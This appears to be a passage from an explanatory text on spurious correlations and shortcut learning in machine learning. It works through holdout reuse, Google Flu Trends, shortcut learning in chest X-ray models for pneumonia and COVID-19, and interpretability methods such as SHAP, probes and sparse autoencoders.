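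Shuffling assumes that the cases could have come in any order, which isn't true of a time series. If we shuffled Yule's death rates, we would destroy their downward trend, and the real correlation of 0.95 would look far stronger than any shuffled one. A fairer test for trending data compares the real correlation with those between simulated independent series that drift in a similar way.

None of these defences detects a selection effect, such as the link between the news agency's name and real articles, because the correlation within the collected articles is not due to chance.

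### Reusing a test set

The safest way to check whether a model has learned a coincidence is to test it on fresh data collected after the model is settled. Collecting that data is expensive, so developers tend to reuse the same held-out cases. Each time they act on the results, the test becomes less independent of the model.

In *The reusable holdout* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how much accidental correlations can inflate a model's measured accuracy. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by a simulated coin toss, so no model could do better than 50% on new cases. They kept 500 variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and let these variables vote on each label. The resulting model scored over 63% on both sets but only about 50% on fresh cases. Each correlation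 was tiny, but when 500 variables vote, accidental correlations of about 0.015 each are enough to produce 63%.

The researchers had used the held-out cases twice, to choose the variables and to test the model. Real projects reuse held-out cases in less obvious ways. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), a longer paper by the same group, lists tuning a model's settings, deciding when to stop training, and entering a competition whose test set stays the same. Lones adds that a benchmark shared across a field can become unreliable even if each team uses it only once, because the model with the best published score may have been the luckiest.

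A set of cases can support many more questions if developers choose the questions in advance. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions that *n* cases can support grows exponentially with *n* if developers don't adapt later questions to earlier answers, but only linearly if they do.

Developers can reduce the damage by splitting the data three ways, so that they tune on a validation set and save the test set for a single use at the end. Dwork and colleagues proposed another method, which lets the developer consult the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. For each question, such as the accuracy of a new model, the program compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, which the developer already knew. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns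 the held-out answer with random noise added. The developer therefore learns very little about individual held-out cases and can't easily fit a model to them. In the coin-toss experiment, the method gave a valid estimate of the model's accuracy. When the researchers gave 20 of the variables a weak real correlation with the label, the method still let them find a good model.

### Google Flu Trends

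In November 2008, Google launched Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels in the United States from people's web searches. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness, but with a delay of one or two weeks. Google could produce an estimate within about a day.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) built the model in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* by comparing weekly counts of the 50 million most common searches with the CDC's flu figures in nine regions. They fitted 450 million small models, one for each search term in each region. For each region they had 128 weeks of data from four flu seasons. A term had to match the figures in all nine regions to rank highly. This made a chance match less likely, but the regions weren't nine independent checks, because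 flu usually peaks in winter in all of them.

Next, they combined the highest-ranking terms and got the best estimates for held-out weeks with the top 45. All 45 concerned flu or related illnesses and remedies. Of the next 55 terms, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and "high school basketball" was one of their topics. Accuracy fell steeply when they added the 81st term, "oscar nominations". The unrelated terms didn't enter the final model, but they show that this kind of search can turn up coincidences.

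Basketball and flu have a common cause, the season, because American schools play basketball in winter, when flu also spreads. But thousands of other searches must also rise in winter, and which of them rank highest depends partly on chance. The ranking favours terms that happened to fit four particular flu seasons, and four seasons contain far less independent information than the count of 128 weeks suggests. The illness terms could have had the same problem, because nearly half of the search volume in the model concerned complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, which have causes other than flu that are also more common in winter.

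The model then passed a test on 42 later weeks that the developers had not used before. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures, while random numbers would have had a correlation of about zero. But those weeks covered another ordinary winter flu season. The developers had left out the weeks outside the flu season because they had no CDC figures for them.

In spring 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared the model's estimates with the official figures:

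| Epidemic | Model | Peak, CDC | Peak, Google | Illness above the usual baseline, Google ÷ CDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | Original | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 |
| Autumn 2009 | Updated | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 |
| Winter 2012–13 | Updated | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 |

The original model almost completely missed the first wave. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by researchers at Google and the CDC, found a correlation of only 0.29 for that wave, after excluding two weeks of intense media coverage. Olson and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.95 over a slightly different period. The two results show that correlation is a poor measure of accuracy here, because estimates can rise and fall with an epidemic and still be far too low.

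Cook and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failure. People searched less for bronchitis and pneumonia than the earlier pattern implied, they may use different words when they fall ill in summer, and they may have gone to the doctor more readily during the pandemic. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures closely. This fits the idea that the original model was partly detecting winter, although nobody has measured to what extent.

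Google updated the model in September 2009, using data from the first wave. The new version had about 160 search terms instead of about 40, and 72% of them contained the word "flu", compared with 14% before. It followed the autumn wave fairly well at the national level. But in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated a peak of 10.6% of visits, when the actual peak was 6.1% and came three weeks earlier. From August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Olson and colleagues suspect that news coverage led healthy people to search for flu. Changes to Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, may also have contributed. Outsiders can't determine the cause because Google never published the full list of terms. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

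The held-out correlation of 0.97 was still informative, because a match that existed only by luck in the first four winters would very probably have failed in the fifth. A model that passes a held-out test, on cases that nobody used to build it, has probably not learned a sampling accident in that source of data. The test can't show that the correlation also exists elsewhere, such as in another hospital or in a flu epidemic that starts in spring. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) says that error rates will probably be close to those in the test if future data come from the same probability distribution as the test data. Its example is a pregnancy test that developers check on teenagers and then sell to middle-aged women, for whom it might work less well.

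## When a prediction based on a common cause holds and when it fails

A correlation that also appears in held-out data often has a common cause. Whether it holds in another place or a later year depends on how that cause acts in the new setting. A model with three quantities is enough to work out when it holds.

Suppose that children who read a lot become good spellers and also pick up general knowledge, while spelling itself does nothing for general knowledge. A school wants to use a spelling test to predict how its pupils will do in a general knowledge quiz. Let Z be how much a pupil reads, X the spelling score and Y the quiz score, each measured from its average. Then

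X = aZ + noise

Y = bZ + noise

The numbers a and b measure how strongly reading affects each score. The noise in each line covers everything else that affects the score, such as luck and lack of sleep, and is independent of reading and of the noise in the other line.

The school predicts Y by multiplying X by a slope s. Its average squared error is Var(Y) − 2s × Cov(X, Y) + s² × Var(X), where the variance, Var, measures how widely a quantity spreads and the covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities vary together. The error is smallest when s equals Cov(X, Y) divided by Var(X). The two scores have only reading in common, so their covariance is ab Var(Z). The variance of the spelling scores is a² Var(Z) plus the variance of their noise. Therefore

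best slope = ab Var(Z) / (a² Var(Z) + Var(noise in X))

If a, b and the variances of reading and of both noises are all 1, the slope is 0.5, so the school should predict a quiz score 1 point above average for a pupil who is 2 points above average in spelling. The average squared error of its predictions is 1.5, compared with 2 if it predicted the average for every pupil and 1 if it knew how much each pupil read.

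If the noise in X triples in variance, perhaps because the school switches to a shorter test, the best slope drops to 0.25. Reading still affects both scores as before, but it accounts for less of the variation in spelling scores. If a teacher instead assigned spelling scores at random, the best slope would be zero, because a pupil's X would no longer depend on reading.

### Four ways the prediction can fail

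Suppose the school goes on using the slope of 0.5 after something has changed:

| What changes | Error with the old slope | Error when predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 2 |
| Noise in the spelling scores triples | 2 | 2 |
| Reading stops affecting spelling (a = 0) | 2.25 | 2 |
| Reading stops affecting the quiz (b = 0) | 1.5 | 1 |
| Reading lowers quiz scores (b = −1) | 3.5 | 2 |
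| A lottery sets the spelling scores, with the same spread | 2.5 | 2 |

In every row but the first, the school would do at least as well by ignoring the spelling test.

The link from Z to X may change. If the pupils switch to audiobooks, they still pick up facts but no longer see how words are spelled, and a falls towards zero. *Toward universal representations of the living* gives the hypothetical example of a hospital warning system that predicts which patients will deteriorate partly from how often the staff order tests and check on them. Presumably the staff monitor patients more closely when they look ill. In a hospital that tests everybody every morning, that clue would disappear, although the patients would be just as ill. A change in the link can also reduce the error. If a doubled, the best slope would be 0.4, but the error for a school that kept 0.5 would still fall from 1.5 to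 1.25, because spelling would reflect reading more clearly.

The link from Z to Y may change instead. b may be zero if next year's quiz is about football, or negative if it is about television programmes that keen readers never watch. The spelling test would look the same, so nobody would notice the problem until the quiz results came in.

People may also alter the feature to get a better score. Suppose the school picks its quiz team by predicted score and the pupils get hold of the spelling list. A pupil who memorises enough words to gain 4 points in spelling raises their predicted general knowledge by 2 points without learning any general knowledge. If everybody gained the same 4 points, the school could subtract them. If some pupils crammed more than others for reasons unrelated to reading, the cramming would add noise to X. The worst case is that the pupils who read least cram the most,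 since they have the most to gain. This lowers a, and if cramming fully made up for the missing reading, a would be zero. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. A developer therefore has to consider how easily people could change a feature without changing its cause.

Finally, the school may use the prediction to decide what to change. If it buys spelling software and the average spelling score rises by 2 points, the model will predict a 1-point rise in the average quiz score, but the quiz scores will not change. This can happen even if the correlation is stable among pupils who never use the software.

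Even if a and b stay the same, the distribution of Z can change in a new environment. In a class where students all read about the same amount, so that Var(Z) is only 0.25, the best slope is 0.2. In a class that reads 2 units more on average, both average scores are 2 points higher, but the model predicts an average quiz score only 1 point higher. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) gives the example of a model that is trained on product reviews, few of which are about books, and then applied to reviews, many of which are about books.

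### Forecasting without causation

A passive forecast, one that nobody uses to change anything, depends only on how often each combination of X and Y occurs. Why those frequencies arise doesn't matter as long as they stay the same. In a second, hypothetical school, spelling really does raise general knowledge, by half a point for each point of spelling. If the spelling scores there have a variance of 2, the noise in the quiz has a variance of 1.5, and all the noise follows a bell curve, the two schools will produce the same pattern of scores. The slope of 0.5 forecasts equally well in both. The schools differ only when somebody intervenes, because raising spelling by 2 points adds 1 point to the quiz in the second school and nothing in the first.

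So a correlation between a feature and an outcome doesn't imply that changing the feature would change the outcome. In the pizza and sushi example, replacing "pizza" with "sushi" leaves the verdict as it was. Eisenstein showed that, conversely, changing a feature can change the outcome even when the two are uncorrelated. Take four sentences that are all equally common:

| Sentence | Verdict |
|---|---|
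| The pizza was delicious | Good |
| The pizza was not delicious | Bad |
| The pizza was greasy | Bad |
| The pizza was not greasy | Good |

The words "not" and "delicious" each appear in one good review and one bad one, so neither word alone helps predict the verdict. Yet adding or deleting "not" reverses the verdict every time. A developer who dropped every word that had no correlation with the verdict would drop the words that determine it.

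Such a perfect balance is rare. If reviewers used "not" in 10% of good reviews and 30% of bad ones, and half the reviews were good, then 75% of the reviews with "not" would be bad. Eisenstein argues that nearly every word in real text correlates somewhat with the verdict, and that you need to know the subject to tell which of these correlations are a threat.

A model may predict best on data like its training data when it uses a non-causal feature. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove this for a linear model. They split each input into a core feature, such as a boat, and a spurious one, such as the blue background behind it. The label depends only on the boat, so a model that could make full use of the boat would gain nothing from the background. To measure how much a model relies on the background, they replace the boat with an unrelated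 object, keep the background, and calculate how much the model's output still varies with the original label.

The result depends on regularisation, a penalty on large weights that developers add to keep a model from fitting the noise in its training data. With no penalty, and more training examples than weights, the model's reliance on the background is zero on average. As the penalty grows, the error on new data of the same kind falls at first, and the reliance on the background rises. Given enough data and some conditions on the features, the error is lowest at a penalty where this reliance is positive and still rising. The penalty keeps the model from giving the boat its full weight, so the model partly compensates by giving weight to the background, which usually appears with the boat.

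Bombari and Mondelli also proved that one type of model with far more weights than training examples behaves like a linear model with a penalty, even when the developer doesn't set one. In their experiments with coloured digits and photographs of boats and trucks, a small neural network relied on the spurious feature even with hardly any penalty. The advantage of relying on the background disappears if objects and backgrounds become independent, because relying on it more then raises the minimum error. *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) reports the same trade-off in one example, where a non-causal model had a lower error than a causally constrained one on familiar data but a higher error when the correlations among the features changed.

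A developer who picks the model with the lowest held-out error may therefore be picking one that relies on the background.

### The pneumonia study

The best-known example of this problem comes from chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether neural networks that detect signs of pneumonia at one hospital also do so at another. They had 158,323 images from three American sources:

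| Source | Images | Patients | Average age | Images with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 47 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 63 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 50 | 1.0% |

They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They used 70% of the patients at these two sources for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. For pneumonia, they used the Indiana images only as an outside test. They measured performance by AUC, which is the share of all possible pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without in which the network scores the image with pneumonia higher. Guessing gives 0.5.

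| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: both pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained on images from a single source did significantly worse at the other large source. Their results at Indiana did not differ significantly from their results at the source they were trained on, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so that test could easily have missed a real drop.

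The network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled images, far higher than on the images from either source alone. The pooled score was higher because over 90% of the pooled pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from NIH. If you pair an image with pneumonia and one without, then roughly 73% of the time the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, so a network can order the pair correctly just by recognising the hospital. When Zech and colleagues ranked the images only by the average rate of pneumonia at their hospital, they got an AUC of 0.861.

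Recognising the hospital turned out to be easy. A separate network, trained to name the source of an image, was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians lay beside the patient to mark left or right. But the token wasn't necessary, since on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. (Bell and Wang describe the pneumonia model itself as having learned to detect the token. The heat maps that showed the token came from the network that named hospitals.)

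To test whether the pneumonia networks used which hospital a patient came from, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both pooled | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
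| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well at Indiana as at home. As the rates moved further apart, it did better at home and worse at Indiana. The individual Indiana figures are uncertain by about 0.09 either way, but the gap between home and Indiana was statistically significant in all four unbalanced sets. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia when it was useful, because the researchers changed how useful it was while keeping the overall rate of pneumonia constant.

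The hospital was the common cause behind the shortcut. It influenced both the rate of pneumonia and the look of the image, the latter through its machines, its technicians' habits and its way of storing files. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Labelling probably contributed too, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

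This common cause was specific to the two hospitals. It would keep working for a service that read only their images, in the same proportions, and 0.931 would be a fair estimate of that service's performance. It would not help a doctor at Mount Sinai, whose patients are all at that one hospital, so the right figure for that doctor is 0.805. Images from Indiana had a third look, and the network's training data didn't show what rate of pneumonia went with it. Pooling didn't obviously make the network worse at Indiana, since its score of 0.815 there was higher than that of either single-source network, but it would have been a mistake to expect 0.931.

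Training a separate model for each hospital doesn't remove the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 portable test images from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The wards and the emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered the reversal only when they looked through the images by hand.

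### Later failures in medical models

*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) reports similar drops across 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, heart traces, lung sounds and discharge notes. The average AUC fell from 0.87 on held-out data from the same source to 0.68 on data from elsewhere. For a model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, it fell from 0.99 to 0.64. The paper attributes the drops to the same cause as inside Mount Sinai. Wards treat patients with different illnesses and use different machines and settings, so traces of the settings correlate with the illness.

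They supported this by training models on scrambled data, shuffling the pixels of each image or the letters of each note until no expert could read them. These models still averaged 0.73 on scrambled data from the same source, but only 0.52 on scrambled data from elsewhere. Some illnesses change the overall brightness of an X-ray, so part of the 0.73 could have come from real signs of illness. But if much of it had, the score should have fallen less on data from another hospital.

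Blocking one shortcut may not help for long. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models that appeared to tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient drank beer. The models could also learn to identify the year of the X-ray, and when the researchers prevented a model from learning one such clue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. A repair can also fail outside the setting where it was made. Other researchers retrained medical image models to reduce differences in accuracy between groups of patients, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. This worked best for patients from the same hospital as the training data, and the differences came back at other hospitals.

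A good average at the new hospital can also hide a failure. Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, describes a study in which Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues trained thousands of models and tested them in a second setting. The models with the best average in the first setting were the worst for 6% to 75% of the cases in the second. The researchers used an algorithm to search for cases where the ranking reversed, so the search itself may explain some of the reversal. They did separate out the cases that models most often got wrong, to avoid mistaking hard cases for misleading correlations.

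### Common causes that last

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested whether models can avoid these failures by using only causes of the outcome. They studied 16 prediction tasks about health, work, education, social benefits and voting. For each task, they used published research to identify the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. For diabetes, these included education and past smoking. They put obesity in a wider group of arguably causal features, because treatment for diabetes can also cause weight gain, and classed high blood pressure as an effect of the disease. Then they trained models on each group in one set of environments and tested them in another.

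In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were more accurate than those restricted to causal features, in both familiar and new environments. They also lost no more accuracy than the restricted models when moved to new environments. Adding effects of the outcome to the causal features also improved accuracy in new environments.

The comparison was rather lopsided, as the researchers classed few features as causal: five of 7,491 for predicting deaths in hospital. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked at the three tasks with the largest gaps. They found that many of the supposedly causal features had the least stable relationship with the outcome, while for many of the others that relationship hardly changed. They suspect that Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or that unmeasured common causes interfered.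 In their own simulation, a model with all the features predicted better than one with only the causal features as long as the non-causal features kept their relationship with the outcome, and worse when that relationship changed sign. Nastl and Hardt say that their results don't contradict the theory, whose assumptions real tables of data rarely meet.

One of these assumptions is that the model has access to all the causes. When it doesn't, proxies are useful. In the school example, suppose the school has only a rough record of how much each pupil reads, with noise of variance 1. Predicting the quiz from this record alone gives an error of 1.5. Adding the spelling score lowers the error to 1.33, even though spelling has no effect on the quiz, because the record and the spelling score together give a better estimate of how much a pupil reads than the record alone.

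*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of Nastl and Hardt's results based on a hidden common cause whose average differs between environments. In the paper's simulation, Y rises with X inside every environment, but a model trained on all the environments together predicts that Y falls as X rises. Giving the model the average and spread of X in each environment corrects the direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden cause improves the predictions further. A non-causal feature can therefore make a model more reliable in a new environment if it still reflects the hidden cause there.

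Knowledge of causes may still help in choosing among such features. *CAFE* (2026) tested a method that uses a rough causal graph to guide how it builds new features, but doesn't ban non-causal ones. Its models kept 91% to 95% of their performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of these three tests, a rival method that built features from correlations alone did worse than a model that used only the original features.

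A prediction's reliability therefore depends on whether the source of the correlation is local or lasting. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* similarly distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds and water, from selection effects, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. The pneumonia study fits neither category neatly. Mount Sinai's patients really were sicker, so the correlation was partly a fact about the world, but one that didn't hold at other hospitals. Heart failure is a more lasting common cause, because it can both enlarge the heart and fill the lungs with fluid wherever the patient lives. *RoentMod* (2025) suggests that chest X-ray models may use one finding as a stand-in for another in this way. Such a model would often be right about the fluid, but could miss it in a patient with a normal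 heart and a lung infection.

Some correlations are of little use even though they hold almost everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so drains often appear in X-rays that show the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) reviews studies that found models, including newer ones trained on both images and text, relying on the drain in several large collections of X-rays. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, a model that relies on them could pass tests at many hospitals. But as Zech and colleagues point out, a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department doesn't have a drain yet, and the model might classify the lung as normal.

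## Finding out which correlations a model uses

A hospital considering buying a model to detect collapsed lungs needs to know whether the model relies on chest drains, and it can't tell from the test score. The developer may not know either, and must find out which correlation the model uses before arguing that the correlation will last.

Finding out which correlations a model uses is fairly easy when the features are named columns. A simple credit formula might add 2 points for every year an applicant has spent in the same job, and anybody can see that by reading the formula. With a more complicated model, the developer can shuffle one column's values among the applicants and measure how much the accuracy drops.

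Images don't have named columns, as tables do. A pixel near the top left corner may show a shoulder in one X-ray and a black border in the next. The model uses patterns across many pixels, and nobody has named or measured these patterns. Text comes in words, but a model may also use the length of an article or the number of words that two sentences share. A neural network turns each input into thousands of intermediate numbers, called internal features, and a single feature often responds to several unrelated things.

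Researchers mainly use six methods to find the correlations:

| Method | What the developer needs | Result | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | The model and some cases | Each feature's share of a prediction | Features with the same information split the credit |
| Heat maps | The model and an image | The regions that most affect the prediction | They show where the clue is but not what it is |
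| Edited inputs | A suspected feature and a way to change it | The change in the prediction | The edit also changes other things |
| Partial inputs | Data with the relevant part hidden | The accuracy that remains | A model with the full input may not use the remaining clue |
| Probes | Internal features, and labels for a suspected factor | How well the internal features predict the factor | The network may contain the information without using it |
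| Sparse autoencoders | Internal features from a large number of inputs | A list of labelled patterns to inspect or remove | The labels are wrong or too broad |

### Attribution scores

An attribution method divides a prediction among the features. SHAP, one of the most widely used, applies a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model estimates how likely customers are to renew a subscription, and its average estimate is 50%. For one customer, it would estimate 70% given only their usage of the product, 65% given only the company's advertising to them, and 75% given both. Usage adds 20 points if we count it first and 10 if we count it second, so SHAP gives it the average, 15. Advertising adds 15 or 5, so it gets 10. The two scores add up to the 25 points between the average estimate and this customer's. With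 more features, SHAP averages over every possible order.

It is tempting to read these scores as facts about the customers. To show why that is a mistake, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, simulated 10,000 subscribers, so that they knew exactly what caused what. They trained a model on eight features and left out two others: how much each customer needed the product, and how many bugs the customer had run into. Then they compared the SHAP scores with the true effects:

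| Feature | According to SHAP, a higher value makes the model predict | True effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More renewals | None |
| Discount | Fewer renewals | Slightly more renewals |
| Advertising to the customer | More renewals | None |
| State of the economy | More renewals | More renewals |

Need for the product is a common cause. Customers who need it use it more, report more of the bugs they find, and renew. The sales staff give the biggest discounts to customers who seem to need it least. In the published code, an increase of one standard deviation in need directly multiplies the odds of renewal by about 3.5, while the largest possible discount, 50%, raises them by only about 19%, so the correlation due to need outweighs the real benefit of the discount.

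The SHAP scores correctly described the model, which did predict more renewals for customers who reported bugs. The finance department could use that model to forecast revenue. But the company would gain nothing by adding bugs to its product, and if it started giving discounts at random, the model would underestimate how likely customers with large discounts were to renew.

Advertising got its high score because the company advertised more to heavy users and to customers with a recent upgrade. Usage and recent upgrades were already in the table, but the training procedure favours simple models, so the model used advertising as a summary of the two. Dillon and colleagues also found that SHAP understated the effect of sales calls, because the number of interactions with a customer was almost the same quantity and received most of the credit. A shortcut could be missed in the same way. If ten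 columns all indicate which hospital a patient attended, each may get about a tenth of the credit, so none will stand out.

### Heat maps and edited X-rays

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined how such networks worked, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021. They trained networks on two datasets, each built from two public collections:

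| Dataset | X-rays without COVID-19 | X-rays with COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| I | 112,120 from one American hospital | 408 from scientific publications and websites |
| II | 96,270 from one hospital in Valencia, Spain | 1,596 from several hospitals in the same region |

(These are the sizes of the full collections. The researchers left out some X-rays, such as side views.)

Dataset I resembled the data behind the published detectors. It had an extreme selection effect: the collection an X-ray came from determined whether it was labeled as COVID-19. Any consistent difference between the collections therefore predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on Dataset I did well on held-out X-rays from the same dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did much worse on Dataset I, even though all of their training images came from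 one region.

DeGrave and colleagues checked two other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's size wasn't the cause. The X-rays from publications might have shown unusually clear cases, but the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

They then drew heat maps, which colour each pixel by its influence on the prediction. Their method starts from an X-ray without COVID-19, gradually turns it into the X-ray in question, and adds up how much each pixel changes the network's output along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the markers that distinguish left from right, arrows drawn on the images, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm.

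A heat map can't show which feature of a highlighted region the network used. *Mask of Truth*, a study of medical images with parts hidden, makes this point about photographs of the retina, where the map may highlight the right place for glaucoma even if the model uses the wrong feature there. Because of this limitation, DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to redraw X-rays from one collection so that they looked like X-rays from the other. When it added COVID-19, it made the lungs cloudier, a real sign of the disease, but it often changed the markers and borders too. The detectors reliably classified the redrawn images as the opposite of the originals, so they must have been using something that the redrawing changed. The test didn't show which changes mattered.

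Editing one feature at a time gave more direct evidence. The researchers swapped the left–right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million in the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 in the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the odds more than the marker did in the negative image, and none lowered them more in the positive image. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another X-ray, where shoulders usually appeared in the positive collection, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These figures come from individual images and don't measure the average effect of either feature.

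The study also found a weakness in tests at other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. If men caught COVID-19 more often than women in both places, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still pass a test at the second hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure how much of the half of the performance that remained at the second hospital came from such shortcuts.

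According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, several hospitals had installed at least one of the faulty detectors, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it to treat patients or only for research.

### Partial inputs, beer and beans

A developer can also hide the part of the input that should matter and see whether a model still predicts well. Giving the fake-news model only topic labels was a test of this kind, and so was shuffling the pixels of the X-rays. If accuracy stays high, the rest of the input must contain a clue. But a model trained on the full input might not use that clue, and the test can also miss a shortcut inside the relevant region. *Mask of Truth* found strong signs of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way but none in the accuracy of glaucoma models, and it warns that shortcuts can be harder to detect there.

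Another approach is to train a model to predict something that shouldn't be predictable from its input. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling did this with knee X-rays in a Dartmouth Health study published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024. They used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites, all from a long-running study of osteoarthritis. The patients had answered questions about their diet when they joined that study. The researchers trained one neural network to predict from the X-rays who avoided refried beans and another to predict who avoided beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers say that the models hadn't found a hidden truth about beans or beer in our knees, but that chance couldn't explain their accuracy either. *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025) quotes the passage.

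A likely explanation is the site where the patient had the X-ray. In an earlier paper on the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the clinical site with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients differed considerably between sites. A site's equipment affects how the image looks, and site correlates with diet because people in different places eat and drink differently.

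Suppose 70% of patients at one clinic avoid beer, compared with 30% at another clinic of the same size. A model that only recognised the clinic would predict beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.70. Real clinics probably differ less than that, so the beer model may also have used other clues, such as the patient's age or sex.

So an implausible correlation that passes a held-out test can be more than a coincidence. The beer model would probably work for new patients at the same five sites, as long as the equipment and the kinds of patients stayed the same, but the test doesn't show why it works. Nobody would believe that knees show whether someone likes beer. If the researchers had trained the network to predict heart disease instead, an AUC of 0.73 might have looked like a medical discovery.

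### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A developer who suspects that a network uses a particular factor can look for it in the network's internal features. To look for the patient's sex, for example, the developer runs X-rays of patients whose sex is known through the network, records its internal features, and trains a small model, called a probe, to predict sex from those features. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical images, cites earlier work that recovered demographic traits from the internal features of radiology models.

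A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the network may not use it. So besides training a network to name the hospital, the pneumonia researchers varied how useful the hospital was for predicting pneumonia.

Probes also require the developer to know what to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to remove this requirement. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the internal features as a much longer list, often 16,000 to a million entries long. Only a few entries are active for any one input, and ideally each stands for one recognisable thing. A language model reads the passages that activate an entry and writes a label for it. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), for instance, one label was about calculation and programming and another about ethics. The developer can then remove any entries that look irrelevant to the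 task.

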